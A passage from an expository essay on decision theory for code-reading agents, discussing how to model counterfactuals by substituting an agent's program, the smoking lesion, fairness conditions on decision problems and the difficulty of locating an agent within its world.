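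Taylor answered by distinguishing the utility function an agent thinks it has from the one its behaviour maximises. The two may differ if the agent goes right on the tenth turn. She conceded that worlds containing such agents may be problematically weird, but thought logical counterfactuals were much weirder. She added that an agent with complicated goals probably came from a different process than one with simple goals, so each odd decision is further evidence about the agent's origins.

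This is a reason to find the other worlds plausible, but Demski objects that the agent should not count their rewards in favour of going right. Taylor's last point strengthens Demski's objection, because it explains how an odd decision could be evidence of a richer world. Demski found the proposal more plausible after the exchange, but still expected it to fail on his example. The one-exception program avoids the problem because it changes only one line of code and leaves the rest of the world as it is, so going right is worth 5 and the agent goes left.

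Taylor and Demski also discussed what information the agent may use when it compares policies. In Taylor's version, it ignores its observations but uses whatever it has worked out about mathematics. Demski had argued that without mathematical knowledge, the agent would have no reason to trust its beliefs about which code produces which behaviour. Demski both liked and disliked the result, which treats uncertainty about mathematics very differently from uncertainty about the world.

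### The smoking lesion

Taylor compared Demski's example to the smoking lesion problem, in which a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Under Taylor's proposal, supposing that the smoker abstains means supposing she is a different sort of person, who is less likely to have the gene. This makes abstaining look healthier than it is, as evidential decision theory also does. With a one-exception replacement, the smoker has the same genes and abstains only this once. Her risk of cancer is the same either way, so she smokes.

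Taylor wasn't sure that she had the right concepts to analyse the case, and others doubt that it is a good test. Yudkowsky and Soares call it badly confused. The case requires an agent who doesn't know her own desires, because they would reveal whether she has the gene. And in a population of evidential decision theorists nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the gene.

They prefer an example in which an agent chooses between $1 and $100. There is a tiny probability that a cosmic ray will make the agent do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, in which case it will need a $1,000 check-up. Suppose the agent almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 is then a sign that a ray has struck, which would leave the agent $900 worse off. An evidential decision theorist therefore keeps taking the $1, which maintains the correlation.

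Taylor's proposal also leads the agent to refuse the $100 if the most probable machine that takes it is a damaged one. The imagined world is worse than the real one here and better in Demski's example, but in both cases the agent passes up easy money because of what taking it would indicate about the agent. A one-exception replacement takes the $100 without any cosmic ray, as does an agent that uses output substitution.

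### The fairness defence

One can defend code substitution by excluding opponents whose behaviour depends on which replacement X uses. Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They accept that any theory can lose in unfair problems, such as one where a mind reader pays a million dollars to people who follow evidential decision theory.

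By this standard, CliqueBot, PickyBot and LenientBot are unfair because they respond to a program's text. TrollBot, JustBot and PrudentBot are unfair because they respond to what it does in other games. In a fair game, if X outputs a, then

Y(X) = Y(A_a) = Y(E_a),

and Y makes the same move against any other program that outputs a. X can then use any of these programs and calculate its payoff correctly. So if fairness is a legitimate requirement, much of the underdetermination disappears.

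But it doesn't answer Demski's objection. His repeated choice is fair, since the payoff depends only on whether the agent goes left or right. The agent makes a mistake because, when it imagines a different program, it also imagines a different world with different payoffs.

Fairness is also hard to define. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, constructs a seemingly fair problem for any theory T. An agent must take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, which is empty if T permits taking it and contains $2,000 otherwise. If T recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If T recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. The boxes have the same contents for every agent, and whoever fills them doesn't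 need to know who will choose.

One reply is that followers of T and followers of a rival theory face different problems, because they can infer different things from knowing their own theory. Skalse considers this plausible but points out that causal and evidential decision theorists who know their own theories would then also face different problems in Newcomb's case, which would make it harder to compare how rich they get.

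Yudkowsky and Soares mention a similar difficulty. If a game punishes everyone who acts like a copy of a particular agent, that agent always loses. They would compare its result with a rival's in a game that punishes acting like a copy of the rival. But they don't know a general, principled way to find the matching game.

A problem for modal agents is defined as fair if agents that take the same action provably get the same outcome. No single modal decision theory does best in every fair problem, for much the same reason as in Skalse's example. But for each provably fair problem, proof-based updateless decision theory does best if given the right finite set of true axioms stating the outcome of each action.

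This result no longer holds if the opponent looks for a proof about the agent's action instead of running the agent. Suppose one problem pays only if Peano Arithmetic proves that the agent outputs a, and another pays only if it proves that the agent doesn't. A constant program can succeed in either problem, but no modal decision theory succeeds in both:

1. A modal decision theory chooses on the basis of what is provable. If Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, everything would be provable, so the theory would choose the same action in both problems.
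2. To succeed in both, it must provably choose different actions. Peano Arithmetic would then prove its own consistency.
3. A consistent system of this kind cannot do that.

Opponents that read code often respond to more than a program's output. If the opponent can run the agent's program to the end, it can respond to the output alone. Otherwise it has to analyse the code, and whether it succeeds depends on how the program is written. So a FairBot with a limited proof search can treat two programs with the same output differently, although nobody designed it to punish a style of programming. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, explaining why Newcomb's problem is fair, say that the predictor rewards agents who one-box "predictably", and how predictable a program is depends on its code.

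A strict fairness condition would therefore exclude many of the opponents that make the subject interesting. It would also exclude PrudentBot, although Barasz and colleagues designed it to judge programs by their provable behaviour. A looser condition could allow opponents that are meant to respond to behaviour but sometimes fail to, but X would then need information about how they fail.

The fairness defence is reasonable when somebody condemns a whole theory because its followers lose to PickyBot. For any program, some possible opponent treats it badly and others well, so one such loss proves little. But the defence doesn't justify a bad choice against a known opponent. PickyBot may unfairly treat X worse than it treats CooperateBot, but X still has a better and a worse action, and code substitution with constant programs picks the worse one.

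### Finding the agent in the world

Replacing X's code requires knowing where that code is. In the tournament, the organiser gives X separate texts for the opponent and the game. A reader of orthonormal's posts objected that the world does not divide cleanly into the agent, other agents and "dumb matter". The reader argued that any theory that starts from this division should explain how an agent could recognise itself and others.

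Even with a complete program for the world, the answer can depend on how someone writes it. Let x be 0 if X goes left and 1 if it goes right, with payoffs of 10 and 5. The payoff is then

10 − 5x.

Suppose X in fact goes left, so x is 0 and the payoff is 10. The formula

10 + 90x

also gives 10, so the two are provably equal. But if someone replaces X with a program that goes right, the first formula gives 5 and the second gives 100. By changing the 90, one can get any answer at all. X must therefore avoid swapping the game's code for an equivalent version before making the replacement. In the tournament it can use the organiser's text, but the physical world doesn't come with an official text.

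The agent's boundary may also be unclear. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment with a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection. In a simulation, it would have evolved an oscillating circuit. On real hardware, it instead used circuit tracks on the motherboard as a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. To replace that circuit in a counterfactual, someone would have to decide whether the tracks and those computers were part of it.

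Demski and Garrabrant point out that people usually study decision problems from the outside, by describing a problem, trying an agent in it and, if it does badly, trying another. But plugging in different agents requires having already divided the universe into an agent and a world with a hole where the agent goes, which Demski and Garrabrant consider most of the work. The agent is inside the problem and cannot observe how the rest of the world depends on it. Demski and Garrabrant consider the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals and that agents simply invent them, but reply that this would still not explain what intelligent agents do when they make decisions.

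In games like the one against a copy, several parts of the world roughly resemble the agent, so X must also specify how many of them to replace.
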